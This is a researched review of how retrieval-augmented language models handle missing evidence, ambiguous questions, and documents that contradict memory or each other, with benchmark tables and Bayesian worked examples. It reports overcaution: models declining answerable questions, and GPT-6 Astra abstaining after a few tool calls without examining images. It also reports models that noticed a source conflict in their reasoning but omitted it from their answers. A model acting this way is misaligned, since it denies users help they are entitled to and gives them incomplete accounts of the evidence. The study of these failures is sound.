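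Other tests support using explicit instructions, though results differ between models. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) told models to output "No answer" when the context lacked evidence, and Llama 3.1 then correctly separated answerable from unanswerable questions 83% of the time. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a competition on multi-turn conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded that it did not know on 79.4% of 97 unanswerable questions, compared with only 23.7% for Qwen2.5-32B. Instructions can also make models decline too often. When Thakur and colleagues used a prompt from Muhamed and colleagues that told models to rely only on the documents, models declined many questions they could have answered.

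A gap in the retrieved documents is harder to notice when the question seems to fill it. Suppose the search returns the 60-day rule without Schedule B, and the customer writes, "Laptops get half the usual period, so how long do I have?" The model can calculate 30 days, although no retrieved document supports the "half". *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested this with school arithmetic problems. All four models challenged an unsupported statement far less often when they could use it to reach an answer. Accepting what someone says is normal in conversation, as the paper acknowledges, but a careful reply would state the condition, "If laptops do get half, you have 30 days."

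### Abstaining too early

Some of the newest models still answer when they lack enough evidence. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about land change from satellite images. On 12 questions with insufficient evidence, each asked three times, ten models each abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions that required recognising something in the images. In these runs it usually stopped after two or three tool calls without looking at an image, whereas runs that ended in an answer typically took five to ten calls. The evidence was often available: Astra declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

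On the 41 questions that needed a map, Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs and was right in 98.0% of the rest. GPT-6 Sol abstained in only 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the rest. Out of 100 runs, Astra would give about 41 right answers and 1 wrong one, and Sol about 72 right and 20 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, Astra scores higher only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.6 points. These are image tasks, and the models may behave differently with retrieved text.

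### Questions with more than one reading

A search can't settle a question when it's unclear what the person wants to know. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) sort such questions by what is unclear. "Who was the president?" leaves out the year, "Who played Annie?" could refer to any of several films, and "Who is Ben Stone?" could refer to any of several unrelated characters with that name.

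Retrieval can make it harder to notice that people share a name. If every passage describes the same Ben Stone, the context contains a definite answer and no sign that the user might mean someone else. If the passages describe two different Ben Stones, a model may combine their biographies.

Su and Cardie gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 55% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer, the models requested clarification on only 0.2% to 4.9% of the same questions. Adding Wikipedia passages lowered that rate for eight models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 2.3% to 0.3%), and left it unchanged for the other two.

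Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. Their evidence for the first claim is weaker, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. For Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 70% and 68%, so it barely distinguished between the two. The instruction to answer directly may have discouraged the models from asking for clarification.

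Telling a model to ask for clarification doesn't reliably solve the problem of ambiguous questions. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* reports that underspecified questions were the hardest category for every model tested. In earlier tests by the benchmark's creators, models tended to pick one plausible reading even when the prompt told them to request the missing details. Instructions therefore seem to work less well for ambiguous questions than for missing documents, although no study here compares the two directly.

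*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a task in pairs rarely asked what an ambiguous reference meant. They usually acted on a guess, and sometimes had to sort out the confusion later. Language models given the same dialogues sometimes did ask. Guessing is reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo, but a customer who is told the wrong return period and relies on it may miss the deadline to return a purchase.

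### Ambiguity in the world and in the model

Whether a model can ask a useful clarifying question depends partly on what it knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film has just one answer, so it can't ask the user to choose between the two films.

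They call the full set of correct answers, across all readings of a question *x*, its world answer support *W*(*x*). The part that a particular model can produce is

$$M(x)=\{y\in W(x): p(y\mid x)>0\}$$

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the model's probability of giving answer *y*. In practice the probability has to be more than negligible, since a model gives almost any text some tiny chance. The number of answers in *W* measures world ambiguity, and the number in *M* measures model ambiguity. The Jungle Book question has a world ambiguity of at least 2, but a model ambiguity of 1 for a model that knows only the 2016 film.

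The model should therefore abstain if *M* is empty, answer if *M* contains one answer, and ask for clarification if *M* contains two or more.

To estimate *M*, Tang and colleagues prompt the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, for example by adding "in the 1967 film". The model then answers the rewritten question several times, and the researchers keep the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. This check removes many invented answers, but it can't remove an error that the model consistently repeats.

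The method chose between answering, asking and abstaining better than the alternatives in most tests. Just describing the rule in a prompt brought little consistent improvement, so the gain seems to come from listing and checking the answers first. The method's advantage in finding the answers was smaller for stronger models. On one standard dataset, GPT-5.5 with the method scored 49 out of 100 for matching the set of answers it knew, compared with 47 when it just listed them once.

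The rule fits what the model knows better than what the user needs. Someone who means the 1967 film will get "Scarlett Johansson" from a model that knows only the 2016 one, and under the rule this is the right decision. The rule also leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. A model might know that there was an earlier film without knowing its cast, and could still usefully ask which film the person meant.

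Retrieved documents can give a model more possible answers to an ambiguous question, but only if they cover more than one reading of it. If the search finds the 14-day return rule for laptops bought in the shop but misses the 30-day rule for online purchases, the retrieved text contains only one answer and no sign that a clarifying question is needed. The model can still avoid misleading an online customer by including the condition in its reply: "You have 14 days if you bought it in one of our shops."

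## What happens when a document contradicts the model's memory?

When a retrieved document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model can make two opposite errors. It can repeat a false document, for example by telling the laptop customer "90 days" based on a forum post, even though it had learned the correct figure of 30. It can also ignore a correct update, answering "21 days" from memory when the current page gives 30.

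A model can repeat a false document or ignore a true update. It can pass a test that covers only one of these errors by always ignoring the documents or always copying them. On a test with equal numbers of false documents and true updates, either strategy scores 50%, so a model has to tell the cases apart to do better.

### How far should a document change the answer?

*BASIL* (2025), a study of how far models defer to their users, uses Bayes' rule as a benchmark for how the models update their beliefs. Bayes' rule is the standard rule in probability for revising a belief given new evidence.

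Suppose a model is 80% sure of answer X and gives the other 20% to Y. It then retrieves a document that gives Y, from a source that is right 90% of the time. If Y is true, the source had a 90% chance of giving Y, and if X is true, it had a 10% chance. The odds of Y against X are therefore

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=9\times\frac{1}{4}=2.25$$

Odds of 2.25 to 1 are a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%, so the model should lean towards the document but say that it is unsure. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, 69% is below the 75% needed to state Y as fact, and the model should report the disagreement instead.

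In this simple case, the model should follow the document over its memory whenever the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in that memory. If the model had given X a 95% probability, the same document would have raised the probability of Y to only about 32%.

The calculation assumes that there are only two candidates and that the model has an accurate estimate of the source's reliability. If there are eleven candidates, and the model's remaining 20% and the source's errors are each spread evenly over the alternatives, the probability of Y is about 65%. The 80% must also be the model's confidence that X is true *now*.

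Models respond to a source's reliability when the prompt states it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept a claim fixed, varied the share of earlier questions its source had answered correctly, and found that more credible sources influenced models more. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models' changes in confidence with those Bayes' rule requires, and found a closer correlation in larger and more capable models. However, a correlation can be high even if every change is half as large as Bayes' rule requires.

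Some models tend to accept or resist suggestions regardless of whether they are correct. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), SmolLM3-3B accepted both correct and incorrect explicit suggestions, GPT-4o-mini resisted even correct ones, and Qwen3-4B came closer to accepting only correct ones.

### ClashEval: false values by degrees

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both errors. They took more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each paired with a page that contained the answer. They then changed the answer on the page by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

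In one case, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation and answered 20 mg from memory, when the correct figure was 30 mg. The model accepted 30 mg from the original page, but it also accepted 45 mg from an altered one. When the page was altered to give 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg.

The table shows how six models of the time responded when only one of the two sources was right. Where the percentages add up to less than 100, the remaining replies matched neither source.

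| Model | False document, right memory: repeats the document | False document, right memory: keeps the right answer | True document, wrong memory: accepts the correction | True document, wrong memory: keeps the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% | 4% |
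| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% | 6% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% | 4% |

These models repeated false documents far more often than they ignored true ones. Llama 3's overall accuracy was 50%, no better than a fixed habit. (The paper also lists a "context bias" of 30% for GPT-4o and 16% for Claude Opus. Those figures are half the rates in the table, apparently because they divide by both kinds of case together.)

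Whether this much trust in documents is a fault depends on how often the documents are right. ClashEval has many more false pages than an ordinary search would return, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If the document were right in 90% of conflicts, Claude Opus would answer about 87% correctly and GPT-4o about 85%, based on the rates in the table, compared with 90% for a model that copied every document perfectly.

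Models adopted the document's altered value less often the further it was from the truth. Bayes' rule predicts this, since a wildly implausible value starts with a very low probability. Models also adopted the altered value less often when they were more confident in their own answer. Each extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the adoption rate by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and subject.

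Wu and colleagues calculated that confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and it was a poor substitute for the 80% in the worked case. Llama 3 gave its closed-book answers an average probability of 73%, but only 23% were correct. For GPT-4o, the figures were 68% and 47%. A system that used these probabilities directly in Bayes' rule would give too much weight to the model's memory.

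Wu and colleagues tried a correction that compares the model's answers with and without the document. It ranks each answer's confidence among other answers produced the same way and keeps the answer that ranks higher. Measured as in the table, GPT-4o then repeated the claims of about 21% of false documents, down from 61%, but ignored 17% of true documents, up from 4%.

Adding four related pages to the prompt also made the models less likely to adopt false values, but they accepted fewer true ones too. GPT-4o's adoption of false values fell from 58% to 38%, while its acceptance of true ones fell only from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus's adoption of false values fell less, from 29% to 24%, and its acceptance of true ones fell more, from 90% to 78%.

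### Crude edits and coherent falsehoods

The way researchers make a false document can reverse their conclusion. Early studies swapped one name for another and left the rest of the text alone. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which London replaces Washington, D.C. in a sentence, making London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. Everything else in the sentence points to that city. The larger models in the study were more likely to stick to their memory after such an edit.

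Xie and colleagues then made the falsehoods coherent. They asked a model a question without documents and had it write the background to its answer. They picked a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. Another program checked that each passage supported its answer, and the researchers dropped questions on which the model changed its answer when given its own background text.

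When models received two such passages and none supporting their remembered answer, they almost always followed the passages. On questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer in 3.7% of the cases where it chose between the two answers, and GPT-4 did so in 8.9%. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts results like these with a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time after name swaps. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

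The result mixes both kinds of conflict, although it is often read as a sign of gullibility. GPT-4 answered only 51% of those questions correctly from memory, and some of the opposing passages were true. In one case, the model named the wrong producer of the film *The Cardinal* from memory, and the opposing passage named the right one.

When the prompt contained both a passage that contradicted the model's memory and one that supported it, GPT-4 chose the remembered answer 65% of the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a preference for the remembered answer follows from Bayes' rule, since two equally reliable passages on opposite sides cancel out and leave the model with its prior belief.

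### Is it right to follow a false document?

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, tested 18 models from 2024 and earlier on about 4,900 questions. The prompt told them to answer "using only the information provided in the context". The benchmark has three tasks:

| Task | What the context contains | Reply that counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Relevant text with the answer removed | "Unknown" | Accuracy 14 to 68 points lower than with the original text |
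| Inconsistent | Documents that support different answers | "Conflict" | GPT-4 models averaged 89%, Phi-3 models 6% |
| Counterfactual | Made-up evidence for a false claim about science | The false claim | GPT-4o scored 47.5% |

For the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks, the prompt also included an instruction to reply "unknown" or "conflict" where appropriate. The "conflict" instruction lowered accuracy on normal contexts from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

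The counterfactual task is harder to interpret. In one question, about why a tree branch floats on water, the context explains at length that wood is magnetic, and a model is marked correct for choosing "wood is magnetic". GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these school science questions correctly without any context, so its score of 47.5% with the counterfactual context means that it often did not choose an answer it had learned was false.

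Ming and colleagues count answering from memory, against the document, as a failure of faithfulness. They are right if a model should rely only on its documents, and someone asking about the plot of a fantasy novel or a company's unusual rules would not want the model to correct them from memory. If the model may also use its memory, the same replies are a success. ClashEval would penalize GPT-4o for following a false document. A developer who trains a model to do better on FaithEval's counterfactual task should therefore expect it to do worse on ClashEval's false documents.

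### Do newer models resist false documents better?

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote a true and a false news-style passage for each of 3,629 questions about dated events. About half the events happened before the models' training ended and half after. The prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed correct if the two conflicted. The table covers the five models tested on both halves.

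| Model | Events before training ended: repeats the false passage | Events before training ended: right with the true passage | Events after training ended: repeats the false passage | Events after training ended: right with the true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 92% | 92% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 34% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 84% | 94% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
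| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 77% | 93% | 83% |

On older events, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini resisted false passages much better than the other three models and used true passages at least as well. Knowing more facts explains only part of the difference. Without a passage, GPT-4.1 mini answered 60% of the older questions and o4-mini answered 62%, yet GPT-4.1 mini repeated more than twice as many falsehoods. On events after training, where models rarely knew the answer, every model repeated at least four out of five false passages. Resistance depended on the model having its own answer to compare with the passage, so it gives little protection on recent news.

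Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and graded the answers, and no person checked its grades. A second model gave the same grade on 92% of a sample of 200 answers.

The newest models also often follow a document that contradicts what they would otherwise answer correctly. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They chose 86 advanced questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model expanded the most plausible wrong answer to each question into a convincing document. Across the five models combined, most answers in a multiple-choice test matched the document. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from memory most often. The models resisted the evidence from FaithEval far more easily, which suggests that tests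 using blatantly false claims, such as that wood is magnetic, underestimate the danger of plausible errors.

About a third of the replies mentioned any conflict, and the models flagged it least often in psychology, where the documents misled them most. In realistic writing tasks with the same documents, the models flagged the conflict in nearly every reply for the least plausible claims but in only about a quarter for the most plausible, which users are also least likely to catch themselves. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their written reasoning but left it out of the answer. All the conflicting documents in this study were false, so the results don't show whether the more resistant models would also reject a true correction.

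Model size has had mixed effects on resistance to misleading context. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested older models of up to 13 billion parameters. The largest was four times more resistant to false statements than the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens from the prompt. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 models were less resistant to misleading context. The misleading context was mainly a set of worked examples that followed a false rule, and larger models are better at picking up rules from examples.

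### The prompt can decide the winner

Lai and Huang also tried a seemingly safer prompt, which told the model to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy and to use it as the primary basis for the answer. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 repeated 75% of the false passages about the older events, up from 43%, and o4-mini repeated 87%, up from 34%. Accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92% to 63% for GPT-5.1, almost entirely because it abstained more often.

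A model can reject a true passage and accept a false one on the same question. Lai and Huang asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in April 2021. After reading the true passage, which named the America First Caucus, o4-mini abstained. After reading the false one, it accepted the invented "Freedom First Caucus". Checks for relevance and internal consistency won't catch a fluent false passage, because it has both.

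In a comparison on 902 recent questions, telling o4-mini to prefer the passage, without asking it to check anything, raised its adoption of false answers from 82% to 97%. Adding a request to check lowered this only to 96%. This suggests that the instruction to prefer the passage was the main cause of the increase, but the prompts also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of each instruction.

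A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge recovered most of the lost answers on older events, including 546 of 552 for GPT-5.1. Accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of the original prompt's. But the test doesn't single out facts that have changed since training, where favouring memory should do the most harm.

### Do models ignore true updates?

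There is less evidence on this error. ClashEval found low rates, but on questions where the model's memory was simply wrong rather than outdated. An outdated memory may be harder to override, since it was once correct and may have appeared many times in the training text.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the written version of a conference keynote, reports that context persuaded models least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than its popularity did. This gives some reason for concern, because changeable facts are the ones for which a shop or a newspaper most needs retrieval. The finding is also in tension with ClashEval, where models accepted the context more readily when they were less confident in their own answers. Contradictory training text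 ought to make a model less confident, and so easier to persuade.

A model can also identify new evidence as relevant but fail to revise its answer correctly. In *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning without retrieval, GPT-5-mini correctly identified evidence that weakened an earlier conclusion 95.4% of the time, but gave the right revised answer only 20.3% of the time.

Two newer designs separate updates from other conflicts. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), which studies why models with search tools fail to use evidence they have found, collects 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended. It asks a model to confirm sometimes the current value and sometimes the old one, so a model that always agrees gets no credit for it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) covers the reverse case, in which the document is out of date and the memory is right. It presents the same medical evidence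 twice, dating the question once before later findings overturned that evidence and once after. It then measures how much less often the model gives the old answer at the later date. A drop from 90% to 85%, for example, would show that the model had made almost no use of the date.

### How the two sources compete inside the network

Memory and documents both affect the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose, as an idealisation, that a document adds 2.2 to the score of Y and memory adds 1.4 to the score of X. At a temperature of 1, the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives Y about 69%, the same as in the worked case. The results match because 2.2 and 1.4 are roughly the natural logarithms of 9 and 4, the odds that the document and the memory contributed in that case. A network could therefore follow Bayes' rule by adding scores, but only if training had made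 each contribution match the reliability of its source.

Researchers have looked for these contributions in attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier text to the point where the model chooses its next token. Some heads, called "memory heads", seem to promote remembered answers, while "context heads" seem to promote answers from the prompt. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which switching off selected heads of either type changed how a model reacted to a conflict.

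The division is less clear than the names suggest. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports work by Li and colleagues in which heads swapped roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Altering one head didn't reliably steer the model towards either source, and the effect of altering several wasn't the sum of their individual effects. Attention heads also aren't the only components involved, as *When Context Misleads* traced part of the tendency to follow misleading examples to neurons in the network's later layers.

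*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a finding by Goyal and colleagues that training a model to follow instructions can make it rely less on its context when that context contradicts its memory.

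## What happens when the sources contradict each other?

In a memory conflict, the model has to choose between a document and what it learned in training. When two retrieved documents disagree, it first has to work out why, because the right reply can depend on the cause. One document may be out of date or wrong, the two may describe different things that share a name, or the matter may be in dispute.

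### Why sources disagree

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions by how their search results relate to one another and defines the appropriate reply for each category. The table lists the five categories, with examples from the paper and the number of benchmark questions in each.

| Relation between the pages | Example | Reply called for | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
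| They agree | When did the Titanic set sail? "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" | Answer plainly, without hedging | 161 |
| They answer different readings of the question | What does "CI" mean in police work? Confidential informant, or circle inspector | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| The matter is disputed | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Summarise the views neutrally | 115 |
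| One is outdated | How many people have been on the International Space Station? 258 by May 2022, 279 by March 2024 | Give the latest figure, and mention older ones if useful | 62 |
| One is false | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives the date of the last episode | Give the right date and ignore the false one | 5 |

The annotators separated the second category from the third by asking whether one person could reasonably accept every claim on the pages. The electronics chain's 14-day and 30-day rules are compatible by this test, but the policy page's 30 days and the help page's 21 days are not.

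Some contradictions disappear when the reader sees more of the page. Google's snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles show that these dates belong to different events in the company's history. A system that cuts documents into short passages can therefore create conflicts that the documents don't contain.

The last two replies in the table require the model to tell which page is outdated or false. The taxonomy has no category for cases where it can't, such as the undated policy and help pages.

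### How common are contradictions?

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) defines a conflict by what happens when a reader answers from one document at a time. Let *a*<sub>*i*</sub> be the answer that a person or model gives to question *q* after reading only document *c*<sub>*i*</sub>. Then

$$q \text{ has conflicting evidence}\iff a_i\neq a_j \text{ for some } i \text{ and } j$$

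The definition is easy to apply, but it counts a reader's mistake as a contradiction and doesn't identify the cause. Up to 25% of the questions in QACC, the study's human-annotated dataset, returned conflicting Google results, even though each question was unambiguous and had a single factual answer.

Cattan and colleagues report a higher rate of conflict, 65% of their questions, but this includes cases where pages answer different readings of the question. Without those cases, the rate is 40%.

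These rates depend on which questions the researchers chose, so they aren't the rates users would encounter. Cattan and colleagues took their questions from datasets known to produce conflicts, yet found only five cases of misinformation, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. Most researchers studying false documents have had to create them. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a benchmark of 736 examples that uses the same categories, found that a web search didn't reliably return every kind of conflict, and added 100 curated examples to fill the gaps.

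### Matching the reply to the cause

Cattan and colleagues gave six model setups about nine search results per question. With an ordinary prompt, 59% to 68% of replies handled the sources appropriately. When a question had one right answer, 87% to 92% of replies included it. These figures are higher because a reply can contain the right answer and still mishandle the conflict. For example, one model wrote that season 5 of *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017 and that the season "was released" on 30 May, presenting the false second date as fact alongside the correct first one.

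The next table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, gave the right kind of reply.

| Relation between the pages | Ordinary prompt | Model first names the relation | Researchers supply the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Different readings | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Disputed matter | 36% | 73% | 88% |
| One outdated or false | 74% | 76% | 80% |

With an ordinary prompt, the model had by far the most difficulty with disputed questions. It often gave only one view, or gave several but leaned strongly towards one. When the pages agreed or one was outdated, it tended to hedge even though the question had a clear answer.

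Having the model name the relation first raised its overall score from 68% to 77%, almost entirely because of gains on the disputed questions. The models named the relation correctly only 53% to 65% of the time. Telling them the correct relation helped least when a page was outdated or false, presumably because they still had to work out which page it was. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies, including its own, though its judgements matched people's on 89% of a sample of 100.

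A useful summary of a dispute also gives the reasons behind each view. Knowing only that sources disagree about fasting is little help to someone with diabetes, who would also benefit from knowing that a favourable page relies on a few small human studies.

### Several problems in one prompt

Most tests contain one kind of conflict at a time, so a model can do well with a single strategy, such as always picking one answer. RAMDocs, the dataset in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, mixes ambiguity, false documents and irrelevant ones. A question about when Michael Jordan was born might come with a passage on the basketball player (1963), one on the professor of the same name (1956), one that falsely gives 1998, and an irrelevant one. A correct reply gives both 1963 and 1956 and leaves out 1998.

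The dataset has 500 questions, with an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 passages each. About 3.8 of those passages support a valid answer. The false passages are real ones in which the right answer was replaced with a plausible wrong one.

With all the passages in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%. The scoring is strict, since a reply must include every valid answer and no false one. If a question has two valid answers and one false one, a model that handles each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right only about 51% of the time (0.8³). The scores can therefore understate how often the models handled individual answers correctly. The paper's own method, in which copies of a model each read one passage and then debate, raised Llama's score only to 34.4%.

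Two further experiments with Llama 3.3 70B varied the number of passages supporting each answer. In the first, both answers were valid and no passages were false. One answer always had a single supporting passage, while the other had one, two or three. Accuracy fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, because the model tended to drop the answer with less support. This is an error, because the birth year of a professor with fewer pages about him is just as correct as the basketball player's.

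In the second experiment, one passage supported each of two valid answers, and the researchers added up to three passages supporting a false one. Accuracy fell by 46%. This result is harder to judge because the false answer had more support than either true one. A careful reader might make the same mistake unless the surrounding text or the model's memory reveals that the false answer was swapped in.

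Manufactured conflicts can also be too easy to resolve. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) built a Chinese-English benchmark from RAMDocs and found that a program following fixed extraction rules got a perfect score, so the passages must have followed a template. When the researchers rewrote the passages to remove the template's cues, their multi-step system did worse than a single call to a language model.

### Can retrieval be worse than nothing?

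Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, used Reddit posts instead of manufactured text. Their benchmark, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, rated by the fact-checkers at PolitiFact, and 16,331 related documents. Models had to decide whether each claim was true or false, with a warning in the prompt that the context might be irrelevant or wrong. The table gives the accuracy of five of the eight models.

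| Model | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | Only misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |

All eight models did best with no documents. In one case, a model reversed a correct verdict on a claim about 2010 after reading a post about the start of the COVID pandemic, even though the post didn't contradict the claim.

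The last column has the most dramatic results partly because the researchers labelled a document misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it. The column still shows that such documents also mislead other models. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar kind of selection to test models on questions that bring up conflicting or unhelpful search results. Its hardest set targets questions that models such as GPT-4.1 almost never answer correctly, so low scores on it are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary searches.

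The columns for retrieved documents are better evidence, because an ordinary search picked the documents. But the search covered only this collection of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 had labelled 72.5% of them as unrelated to their claims. The models may also have seen PolitiFact's published verdicts in training, which would raise their scores without documents. RAGuard therefore shows that models can check well-known political claims less accurately with forum posts than from memory, but not that retrieval harms fact-checking in general. o4-mini's loss of less than a point could be due to chance.

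Zeng and colleagues also gave 64 claims to four people. The two with little political knowledge did better with the documents, and the two with PhD-level training in neighbouring fields did about as well with them as without. Four people are too few for a firm comparison with models, but their results suggest that the documents weren't impossible to handle.

### Weighing evidence or following its stance

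A model might reach the right verdict because it assessed the evidence, or only because the document it received happened to be right. Amirshahi (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo.

The first of the thesis's two studies tested six models on health questions from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search engines. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), the TREC guidelines count a document as helpful if it agrees with medical consensus and gives correct, credible and useful information. The thesis compared eight types of document, including helpful ones, harmful ones from the collections and adversarial ones generated to mislead, and varied how the question was framed.

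Helpful documents brought the models' answers almost completely into line with medical consensus. They also removed most of the differences between models, so a test that supplies only good evidence can't show which models are fragile. Adversarial documents written from scratch could reduce agreement with the consensus to nearly zero, and they did more damage than naturally occurring harmful pages. The models were more robust on COVID-19 questions than on general health questions.

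The second study asked five models to verify scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours from the news. When Amirshahi replaced a supporting document with an opposing one, the models often reversed their verdicts. Their verdicts also tended to be unstable when they had both documents, and the order of the documents affected the result.

Amirshahi concludes that models tend to reproduce the stance of their documents instead of assessing credibility, but the reversals alone don't establish this. If a model knows nothing about a rumour and receives one document, it is reasonable for its verdict to follow the document, and the documents-only ideal requires it. The effect of document order is a clearer fault, since swapping two documents adds no evidence about the claim. The collapse on health questions also supports the conclusion in cases where the models already had the right answer in memory.

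A single helpful document among adversarial ones substantially improved the models' answers, which is evidence that models don't simply side with the majority. The document may have worked by supporting what the models already knew, as in experiments by Xie and colleagues where GPT-4 favoured its remembered answer once one passage backed it.

### What could a model weigh?

When pages disagree, a careful reader can judge between them mainly by their dates, their authority, how many are on each side, and whether they are independent of one another.

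A later publication date is a good reason to prefer a page if the fact can change, like the number of visitors to the space station, but not if the fact is fixed, like the date a television season premiered in 2017. Even when the fact can change, a page published yesterday may repeat a figure from years ago.

Authority depends on the subject. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) mentions a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that always ranks newspapers above individuals would get that case wrong. For the laptop customer, the shop's policy page has more authority than any outside page, because the shop sets the policy.

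The number of pages matters only as far as they are independent. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each page is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one page multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Three independent pages that agree multiply them by

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3\approx 12.7$$

If two of the three pages are copies of the first, they would agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so they add no evidence and the odds still shift by a factor of only 2.3. Starting from even odds, three independent pages that agree give a probability of about 93% that they are right, while one page and two copies of it give 70%.

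Whether the sources are independent can change which answer is more likely. Suppose three shopping blogs, each right 70% of the time, give a shop's return period as 21 days, while the shop's policy page, which is right 90% of the time, gives 30. The policy page contributes odds of 9 to 1 for 30 days. If the blogs are independent, their combined odds for 21 days are 12.7 to 1, so the overall odds for 21 days are 12.7/9, or about 1.4, a probability of 59%. If the blogs copied each other, they count as one source with odds of 2.3 to 1, so the overall odds are 2.3/9 and the probability of 21 days is about 21%.

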